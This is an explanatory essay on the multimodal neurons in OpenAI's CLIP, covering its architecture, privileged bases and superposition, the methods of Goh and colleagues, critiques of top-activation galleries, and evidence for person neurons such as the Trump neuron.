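# Person and concept neurons in CLIP as evidence for single-unit coding

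## CLIP, its neurons and what makes an axis special

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. That same year, OpenAI researchers reported that some single neurons in CLIP respond to one person, place or idea whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The finding bears on an old debate about whether a network represents a concept with one neuron or many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, traces the view that concepts are spread over many neurons to 1986 work by Hinton and others. The question of one neuron or many makes good sense for some layers of CLIP and hardly any for others, because of how the network is built.

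### Learning from pairs

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. They used 500,000 search terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its more searched-for articles, and took up to 20,000 picture-text pairs for each term. Famous people and places were presumably well covered, since many have such articles.

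CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict a picture's caption word by word. It learned slowly because many different captions can suit the same picture. A simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order, learned three times as fast. Matching each picture in a batch to its caption was an easier task still. It made learning another four times faster, and it became CLIP's training task.

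CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector. A learned matrix then maps that vector into a space that both encoders share (the joint embedding), and a last step scales it to length one. For vectors of length one, the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. A training batch holds N = 32,768 pairs, which gives N² similarities s_ij between picture i and caption j. Only N of these belong to true pairs, against roughly a billion that do not. The loss for picture i is

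−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

and it falls as the true caption's similarity rises above those of the other captions. A mirror-image loss compares each caption with all the pictures, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts; CLIP learns it along with the weights.

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of them. The user puts each category's name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the phrases, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. This way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

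### Two kinds of image encoder

Radford and colleagues built eight versions of CLIP's image encoder, five ResNets and three vision transformers. The neurons are in different places in the two designs.

A ResNet passes the picture through a stack of blocks. Every layer has a number of channels, and each channel applies one learned pattern at every position, which yields a map of where the pattern matches. A block ends with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After the last block, CLIP condenses the maps into a single vector by a step called attention pooling, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write out. Let z_i be the list of all channel values at position i, with z_0 standing for their average over the whole picture. Leaving aside a small learned correction for position,

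image vector = Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h z_i W^h

Here h indexes the attention heads, which each weight the positions differently; a_i^h is the weight of position i in head h for this picture; and W^h is a matrix fixed after training. Each row of W^h belongs to one neuron, so an active neuron moves the image vector along one fixed direction per head, and the picture determines only how far. Because the rows differ between heads, one neuron can move the vector in several directions at once.

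A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. It also has one extra vector, the class token, that ends up as the output. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe the two kinds of layer, which alternate. Attention layers move information between patches. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one patch at a time. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a GELU (a smoothed relative of the ReLU) to each resulting number, and multiply by another matrix. The numbers just after the GELU are the transformer's neurons. A neuron with activation p adds p times a fixed vector to the residual stream.

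ResNets also have running sums, but Bu and Gandelsman point out that a ReLU follows every addition. The transformer applies no such function to its residual stream.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron, or unit, is one channel of a layer, read after the nonlinearity (ReLU or GELU). The state of a layer with n neurons is a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of neuron 12 plus 0.8 of neuron 40, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. If a concept lies along an axis, a researcher can find it by examining neurons one at a time. In a distributed code, a pattern over many neurons represents the concept, and any one of them may be hard to interpret on its own.

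Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and they treat each feature as a direction. The state of a layer is then x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. A representation is basis-aligned if every Wᵢ has a single non-zero entry, so that each feature has a neuron to itself, and partially basis-aligned if every Wᵢ has only a few non-zero entries.

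Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of others. This interference does little harm when features are rare and seldom coincide. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

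A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A layer in superposition must contain some polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise in other ways, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes the possibilities. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons, and so no superposition, can still be full of polysemantic neurons if the feature directions sit at an angle to the neuron axes. Superposition can also occur without a distributed code. For example, a hundred neurons could each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with every feature still represented by just one neuron. Finding a neuron with two meanings therefore doesn't show which of these arrangements produced it.

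### Which axes the architecture makes special

Elhage and colleagues explain why features might line up with neurons using the idea of a privileged basis, a set of axes that something in the architecture or the training makes different from all other directions. As far as the architecture is concerned, a layer's axes are arbitrary if we can rotate the layer's space and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate without changing what the network computes.

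For the joint embedding they are. Let x be the vector of a picture, y the vector of a caption, and Q any rotation matrix, which means that QᵀQ is the identity. Then

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy

Applying the same rotation Q to the image embedding x and the text embedding y leaves every similarity unchanged. The loss is unchanged too, because it depends only on the similarities and the temperature. Since learned matrices produce x and y, Q can be absorbed into those matrices, and the rotated model is another setting of the same weights with the same loss. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* and report a pattern that fits it. After centring, independently trained CLIP-type models differed by roughly one orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They fitted the map on pictures alone, and it also aligned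 the captions. The angles between pictures and captions were largely the same across models, but the axes differed.

Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, tested this on one of OpenAI's CLIP transformers with 5,000 captioned pictures. The model ranked the correct caption first for 36.56% of the pictures. They then randomly paired the coordinates and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, the same way in both the image and caption embeddings, and accuracy stayed at 36.56%. Rotating only the caption embeddings reduced it to 0.00%. The experiment is narrow because a 90-degree rotation only swaps axes and flips signs, but the algebra above covers every other angle.

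A ReLU layer behaves differently, because rotating and then applying ReLU can give a different result from applying ReLU and then rotating. In a layer with two neurons, ReLU leaves the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged because neither has a negative entry. If the space is first rotated by 45 degrees, the states become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU changes the second to (0, 0.71).

The original layer kept the states (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) distinct, but after the rotation and the activation function both become (0, 0.71), and no later weight matrix can separate them. The GELU's effect also depends on the choice of axes. In a study of training algorithms, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proved that a fixed function applied to each coordinate separately can commute with every rotation only if it is linear. The same algebra applies to activation functions.

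Like the joint embedding, the transformer's residual stream has little built-in preference for particular axes. Layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, depends slightly on the axes. In a ResNet, the ReLU after every addition fixes the axes throughout the network.

| Place in CLIP | What acts on it | Axes special by design? |
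|---|---|---|
| ResNet channels after a ReLU | ReLU, one channel at a time | Yes |
| Transformer MLP neurons | GELU, one neuron at a time | Yes |
| Transformer residual stream | Matrices that can absorb a rotation | No |
| Joint embedding, both designs | Dot products | No |

The "no" entries concern design only, because the training algorithm can also single out axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a few dozen of the 1,280 coordinates in a language model's residual stream took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each weight. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same small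 language model twice. The extreme coordinates appeared with Adam but not with plain gradient descent plus momentum, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam, so its residual stream and joint embedding may have favoured axes too, although extreme values on an axis would not show that the axis represents a concept.

CLIP's joint embedding can have structure even if its axes are arbitrary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs spread evenly in all directions, as pure noise would. The test found structure in these embeddings but not in those of white-noise images. To find the preferred directions, Zhao and colleagues had to search for a rotation that gave each picture a few strong components and many weak ones. The joint embedding can therefore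 represent concepts, but there is no reason to look for them in individual coordinates.

### What a special axis does and does not buy

Examining single neurons is sensible in a layer with privileged axes, and Elhage and colleagues claim no more than that. On their account, the nonlinearity makes features more likely to align with neurons, while superposition makes them less likely to, and measurement is needed to tell which effect is stronger in a given layer.

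There is some direct evidence for the incentive. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) on simple image collections, with activation functions whose special directions did not coincide with the ordinary axes. In one case a layer of 24 neurons had 48 such directions. After training, the layer's activity clustered around the directions that the activation function singled out, and it showed no preference for the ordinary axes. Before training there was no clustering. *Isotropic Activation Functions* goes a step further: *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines nonlinearities that do commute with rotation, and treats the individual neuron as a by-product of the functions that designers happen to choose. I

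n networks as small as Bird's the clustering is suggestive, but it does not tie any one direction to a concept, and CLIP has far more to store.

### Three claims about a neuron

If a neuron in one of CLIP's ReLU layers activates for pictures of one celebrity, three different claims might follow. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the neuron is selective, meaning that it responds to this person and to little else. A gallery of the pictures that activate it most cannot establish this, because it leaves out those that activate it moderately. Testing selectivity requires pictures from the whole range of activation, a count of how many show the person, and a count of how many pictures of the person fail to activate the neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard for directions they had extracted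 from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another model grade, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated each direction fitted its supposed meaning. A neuron that responds rarely is not necessarily selective. In a CLIP transformer, Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron had a sizeable effect, through the later attention layers, on fewer than 2% of images, yet a single neuron could represent things as unrelated as ships and cars.

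Alignment is the claim that, across a whole layer, concepts are easier to find along neuron axes than along other directions. Finding many selective neurons doesn't prove this without a comparison. A neuron may look selective only because its axis is near the direction that carries the concept, say 30 degrees away. It will then respond strongly to the concept's strongest examples, but its weaker activations will include other things. A search through thousands of directions of any kind will also turn up a few that look meaningful. A fair test compares neurons with random directions, or with directions chosen by an algorithm, in the same layer, using the same pictures and scoring rule. Researchers have done this by rotating the axes of real networks.

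A further claim is that the model relies on the neuron to produce its output, and testing this requires an intervention. Templeton and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement from specificity. Changing the activation should change the model's behaviour in the way the supposed meaning predicts. For CLIP, the test would be to silence the celebrity neuron and check whether the similarity between the celebrity's picture and name drops while the scores for other pictures stay the same.

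If ablating a neuron has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the neuron activations in one layer of a CLIP transformer with their averages, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only what those neurons contributed through the later attention layers, so that the rest of the network could not adjust, accuracy was 29.6%. Raising a celebrity neuron's activation far above its normal range may well change the output, but that shows only that later layers are sensitive to the neuron. The model might still recognise the celebrity in an ordinary photograph by other means.

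## How the neurons were found and what they respond to

Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read words in pictures. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the first multimodal neuron, one for Spider-Man, while looking through the pictures that most strongly activated individual neurons.

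The team found such neurons in every size of CLIP they examined. They mostly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scaled up fourfold, partly because one of their main tools worked badly on the largest models, for reasons they could not identify. They focused on the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons and ends in a ReLU, so its axes are privileged. They also looked at an experimental version of CLIP that had learned to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed much the same. Training the model to match images to captions is therefore probably not essential, and learning from captions may be enough.

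### The tools

The simplest tool is a gallery of dataset examples, the pictures from a large collection that activate the neuron most. Its weakness is that things occur together in photographs, so the gallery may not show which of them the neuron responds to. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to curves but had many clocks among its top pictures because clocks contain curves.

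Feature visualization generates a picture that activates a neuron. The procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly between steps. The result helps to separate what activates the neuron from what merely accompanies it. For example, if a neuron responds to a clock only because of its curved edge, the picture need not include a clock face.

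Goh and colleagues also turned English words into pictures of text and recorded which words activated each neuron most. The test uses only CLIP's image encoder, not its text encoder, so any response to a word's meaning shows that the image encoder can read the word.

A further check used the text encoder. A search program altered a caption step by step to match a chosen neuron as closely as possible. For a neuron that responds to happiness, the search produced garbled phrases containing "smile" and "happiness". These examples are encouraging, but the team picked them from a larger set.

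### Drawing one facet at a time

Feature visualization works poorly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of a neuron for grocery stores, which has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A single optimised picture tends to mix the two or show only one. To address this, they collected the pictures that activate a neuron, grouped them by similarity, averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each group, and started the optimisation from that blurred average instead of from noise. Olah and colleagues used a simpler method. They optimised several pictures at once and added a reward for differences between them, but this reward sometimes introduced irrelevant objects such as stray eyes.

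For CLIP, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses the theme. To get the face facet of a neuron, they first collected pictures of faces and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum used as a classifier) to tell them from ordinary pictures, using the activity of an earlier layer. They then looked for the picture x that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

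The function g turns the picture into the activity of the earlier layer, and f turns that activity into the neuron's activation, so the first term is ordinary feature visualization. The vector w holds the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f is how fast the neuron's activation changes with each entry of the earlier layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product g ⊙ ∇f roughly measures how much each entry contributes to the neuron, and w gives more weight to the contributions that are typical of faces.

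A small example shows why the second term includes the gradient. Suppose the earlier layer has one channel for eyes and one for hair, both with activation 3 and probe weight 1. The target neuron's gradient is 2 with respect to the eye channel and 0 with respect to the hair channel. The second term then gives a value of 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 for eyes and 0 for hair. The more obvious objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), would give 3 for each and fill the picture with hair that doesn't affect the neuron. Goh and colleagues tried that version and got much worse pictures.

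Besides faces, the themes included written text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. Because the researcher chooses the theme, a face in the face facet is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces in ordinary photographs. The facet shows what a face would have to look like to excite the neuron, which is useful once dataset examples have established that faces excite it.

### Neuron 244

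The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in the layer. Goh and colleagues compared it with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, a general detector of people.

| Kind of picture | CLIP, neuron 244 | InceptionV1, neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Spider-Man in costume; spiders | People's faces |
| Drawing | Spider-Man comics; spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written word | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

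A photograph of a man in a red costume, an ink drawing and the written word "spider" share almost no shapes or colours. The connection between them must come from how people use the pictures and the word, which CLIP could learn from captions. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet's category labels, and that training does little to reward reading names. However, this comparison involves only two hand-picked neurons, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain unnoticed multimodal neurons.

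Neuron 244 also responds to more than its nickname suggests. It responds to real spiders, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. These responses would be errors in a detector for one fictional character.

### The families

Goh and colleagues sorted neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand. They labeled each neuron after looking at its visualizations and hundreds of pictures that activated it.

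Region neurons respond to a part of the world, from a hemisphere down to a single city. Their triggers include place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife, well-known politicians and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. When the researchers showed the model a world map without labels, many of these neurons responded to the right part of it. Every model they examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to cover it with a Europe neuron. Region neurons are also loosely hierarchical, in that the neuron for the United States generally doesn't respond to places that have a more specific neuron, such as the West Coast.

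Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden, and it also responds to the written slang "OMG!". Religion neurons respond to a faith's symbols, buildings and texts, and brand neurons respond to companies much as person neurons respond to people. OpenAI's announcement of the study lists neurons 75, 587 and 122 for styles of art and neurons 17, 202 and 310 for counting. The counting neurons respond to repeated copies of the same person or thing. Other families of neurons respond to holidays, colours, times of day and fictional worlds. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

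CLIP's neurons also respond to the meaning of some non-English words. A neuron for positive feeling responds to pictures of the words "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The team found no case of CLIP responding to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script, although Arabic or Chinese writing does activate the neurons for the matching regions.

The announcement describes some ugly associations: a Middle East neuron (1895) with a link to terrorism, an immigration neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that is active both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. Galleries are useful for finding such cases, because even one bad association is worth knowing about, however common or rare these neurons are.

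### How many neurons make sense

To estimate how much of the layer they could interpret, Goh and colleagues judged each neuron in a sample of 50. They called 38 interpretable (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%). Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic, though each of their facets made sense, and 3 (6%) remained unclear. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in judging the neurons.

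The researchers themselves judged how interpretable the neurons were, and they surveyed the layer using visualizations, top pictures and top words. They write that, in their experience, neurons seemed more interpretable than random directions in the same layer, but they don't report what share of random directions they would have called interpretable from the same materials.

An experiment on Google's language model BERT shows how much this control can matter. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compiled sets of ten sentences that scored highest on one coordinate of BERT's final vector, scored highest along a random direction, or were picked at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and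 14% of the random sets. Top examples do tend to share a pattern, but in BERT this was just as true for random directions as for single coordinates.

The result doesn't carry over directly to CLIP. The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons belong to the output of BERT's residual stream, so we should expect them to roughly tie with random directions. Neurons in the ReLU layer that Goh and colleagues studied may well beat random directions, but we can't conclude that from the 76% figure.

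Later work has been slow to add the missing comparison between neurons and other directions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model in place of a human judge. The model looked at the top 20 pictures for each neuron in two groups: neurons with a close match in another model, and randomly chosen neurons. This baseline helps test whether matched neurons differ from typical neurons, but it doesn't compare neurons with other directions.

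The count of region neurons relied less on judgement. Goh and colleagues compiled a list of geographic words: continents, countries, provinces and cities, the adjectives and names of peoples that go with them, and currencies. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five top words were on the list. In other CLIP models the share was between 2% and 4%. This rule misses neurons whose top words only suggest a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. The team therefore grouped neurons by how many of their five top words were geographic and estimated what fraction of each group were region neurons. This gave about 4% of the layer, or roughly 100 neurons, and a looser definition would raise it to 8%.

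CLIP produces similar activity for related words, so a random direction that lies near "Kenya" may also lie near "Uganda". Getting five place names out of five is therefore less surprising than it would be if the words were independent draws from a dictionary. Running the same test on random directions would have taken little effort, since it needs no human judge.

### The case against top pictures

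Five months before the CLIP study appeared, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpreting neurons from striking example images is unreliable. They think researchers should be most suspicious of the images that impress them most, because such images lead people to assume that the examples are typical of the neuron, that the neuron handles some definable part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

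One example, borrowed from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that detects random noise, like the static on an untuned television. Feature visualization may produce a plain grey square for this neuron, because grey is the average of all noise pictures and a noise detector could respond most strongly there. Real noise pictures almost never look like that, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them lie far from the average. The input that activates the neuron most would then resemble none of the pictures it responds to in practice.

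*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 pictures that most activated this neuron, 98% showed monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by a standard that other researchers had used. But the collection held 1,241 pictures of monarch butterflies. Only 59 of them were in the top 60, and 72 did not activate the neuron at all. When the activation threshold was set low enough to include most of the butterflies, more than 99% of the pictures above it showed something else. Rarity partly explains that last figure, since butterflies made up fewer than one in 500 of the pictures and even a good detector would have raised many false alarms, but it does not explain the low hit rate.

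The choice of pictures or sentences can also change what a neuron appears to respond to. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested coordinate 221 in BERT on three sources of text and found a different pattern in each, though each pattern looked convincing by itself. The Quora sentences that activated the coordinate most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events introduced by a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things from pockets and briefcases.

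The pictures that most activate a neuron may also account for little of its effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, silenced the neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the output changed for each of 50,000 pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that most activated a neuron accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. The top 100 are only 0.2% of the pictures, so each had several times the average effect, but the other pictures still accounted for nearly all of the total. A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. One neuron in the last block responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) similarly reports that blocking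 the highest activations across a whole layer changed predictions about as much as blocking lower ranges.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the most relevant test for CLIP in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people the pictures that activated a neuron most and least, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For neurons from nine models, including a ResNet-50 trained the CLIP way, people were right about 80% of the time when the new pictures also came from the extremes of activation. The researchers repeated the test on the CLIP model and an ordinary ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme pictures, from around the 99th percentile of activation, and scores fell sharply. Optimised pictures were less helpful as examples than real ones even in the easier version, and people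 who saw them in the harder version scored close to chance. The test drew neurons from many layers, and the later layers of the CLIP models scored clearly better than the early ones, which favours Goh and colleagues.

A neuron's top pictures leave most of its behaviour undetermined, and they can even be faked. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes how to alter a network to change a neuron's top pictures while maintaining the network's accuracy. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that no method of this kind can rule out such tampering without strong assumptions about the network. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI did this to CLIP.

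### Labelling the whole range

Goh and colleagues shared much of this worry, and for three neurons they did not rely on the gallery alone. They adapted a method from *Curve Detectors*, for which Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron.

For CLIP, the team divided each neuron's activation range, from its most negative value to its highest, into equal intervals and drew the same number of pictures from each. They used the value before the ReLU so they could also see what inhibits a neuron. They had to search millions of pictures to fill the outermost intervals. Cammarata then sorted the pictures into categories, again without seeing the activations, and the team plotted each category's share at each activation level. He labelled more than 1,500 pictures in all for three neurons, which respond to Donald Trump, mental illness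 and part of Africa.

The mental illness neuron responded much as its gallery suggested. Its strongest activations were all in categories of negative mental states, while drawings or photos of sadness activated it less strongly. Sport, pets and travel gave negative values. These help describe the neuron, but the ReLU sets them to zero, so they don't affect the image vector.

Goh and colleagues call one unit the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They labelled more than 400 pictures for it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations came mostly from pictures of people with a shared ethnicity. This break between medium and strong activations was clearer than in any other neuron they had studied closely. The team suggest that it reflects the strength of the evidence,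 because a Ghanaian flag is rare but almost conclusive about the place, whereas a face is a weak hint present in every picture of a person. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues more generally that middling activations can reveal associations that the top examples miss.

A reader of the plot could still get the wrong impression of what the neuron mostly does, because every interval contributes equally many pictures, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. Cammarata and colleagues dealt with this for their curve neuron by weighting each activation level a by how often it occurs, p(a), and by its size:

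share of category c = Σ_a a · p(a) · P(c | a) / Σ_a a · p(a)

If an activation of 5 is 100 times as common as an activation of 20, the weaker level contributes 25 times as much to the total (500 for every 20). With this weighting, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the curve neuron's total activation. A similar calculation for the Africa neuron would probably give ethnicity a much larger share than flags, and "ethnicity neuron" might then be the more accurate label.

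The plots also don't show what share of Ghana pictures activate the neuron (recall), only what is in the pictures that activate it to a given level (precision). Any Ghana pictures that leave it inactive would be lost among the enormous number with activations near zero. Measuring recall requires collecting pictures of the subject first and then checking the activations, which the team did only for the Trump neuron.

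Blind labelling answers the objection well for the neurons on which Goh and colleagues used it. The single labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, but he could not have fitted his labels to activations he didn't see. However, the team used the method on only three of about 2,560 neurons, which they chose because they were interesting. For one of the three, the images that produced medium activations showed a different pattern from those that produced the highest. Neuron 244, the best-known example in the study, was not among the three, so its gallery is the only evidence for what it responds to. Some of the 38 neurons behind the 76% figure might also look less consistent if someone labelled their medium activations.

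### Topics

Goh and colleagues reject the term "grandmother neuron", which neuroscientists use for a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother, because CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to related things. The Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and the morning neuron also responds to pictures of breakfast. Some neuroscientists use "concept neuron" for brain cells with similarly wide responses, but Goh and colleagues avoid that term too because they fear it would lead people to read too much into an artificial network.

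The researchers prefer to think of the neurons as a visual version of topic features. Language models commonly learn to represent what a text is about, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Because CLIP has to match pictures with captions, either its text encoder must lack such features or its image encoder must develop counterparts. The image encoder does seem to have them. When the researchers measured its activity on pictures of words and subtracted the average over many words, the nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation".

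This reading fits the evidence better than a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts. Spiders, Peter Parker and the villains of the comics all belong to one topic, and Ghanaian flags and faces belong to another. But it also makes the claim of selectivity harder to test, because a topic has no clear boundary and almost any stray response can be counted as related. Gale and colleagues could count butterflies because ImageNet has a butterfly label. To run a similar test for a topic, someone would have to decide what belongs to it before looking at the activations.

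## Neurons for particular people, in CLIP and in the human brain

A labeller can usually tell whether a photograph shows Donald Trump, so a neuron for a person is easier to test than a neuron for a topic. Goh and colleagues tested their Trump neuron more thoroughly than any other. They also had in mind a 2005 report of cells in the human brain that each responded to one celebrity, in a few cases even to the celebrity's written name.

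### The Donald Trump neuron

The neuron responds strongly to pictures of Trump in many settings, including caricatures and effigies, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. For the blind labelling, the team collected about 650 pictures from across the neuron's range. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, where one standard deviation is the typical variation across the dataset. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures were related to Trump. Activations in CLIP have much thicker tails than a bell curve, on which a value that high would essentially never occur. The "related to Trump" label also covers pictures that don't show him, such as a picture of a hat.

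Pictures of people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate the neuron more weakly. The most negative values came from musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled pictures concerned black or gay rights, so the team also searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each without looking at the activations. These pictures reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, and the values were lowest for specific symbols such as the rainbow flag. As with the mental illness neuron, though, the ReLU removes these negative values before they can affect the image vector.

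To compare people, Goh and colleagues searched for "X giving a speech at a microphone" with eleven names, discarded pictures without a clear view of the face, and plotted each person's median activation. The chart runs from Trump, Pence and Bannon at one end, through Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz, Barack Obama, Hitler, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, to King and Nelson Mandela at the other. The researchers remark that the response matches an informal sense of how closely people are associated with Trump. Clinton was his opponent, so association here seems to mean appearing in the same news, regardless of politics.

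Everyone in these pictures is at a microphone, so the setting can't explain the differences, but other things might. A picture of Pence speaking may have a Trump campaign sign in the background, and Pence, like Trump, is an older white man in a suit. Pictures of printed names would help separate these explanations, because the word "Pence" doesn't look like Trump.

### Precision and recall

The 90% figure is a precision. It leaves open the recall, the share of Trump pictures that activate the neuron this strongly.

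Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures of a person and a million other pictures, and 300 pictures of the person and 30 others activate the neuron above a certain threshold. Precision is 300 out of 330, or 91%, and recall is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. A plot like the one for Trump would not show that the neuron misses most pictures of the person. The 700 missed pictures would have activations near zero, as would almost all of the million others, so they would make up only about 0.07% of the pictures in that interval. If the team drew 50 pictures from it, they would probably find none of the 700.

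Precision also depends on how common the person is in the collection. If the collection had ten million other pictures instead of one million, about 300 of them would pass the threshold, and precision would fall to 50%. The neuron and its 30% recall would not change.

The chart of named people provides some evidence about recall, since by definition half of the Trump photographs lie above his median. However, these photographs show his face clearly, so they are presumably among the easiest to recognise. Recall could be much lower for pictures of him in a crowd or from behind. Goh and colleagues warn that pictures from an image search may not be representative.

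### Which people have a neuron

Other person neurons, including the one for Spider-Man, respond to a similar range of stimuli, though there is less evidence for them. A Jesus neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name, and its feature visualization shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. A Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols and historical documents, and more loosely to German food. Goh and colleagues also mention a neuron for Lady Gaga.

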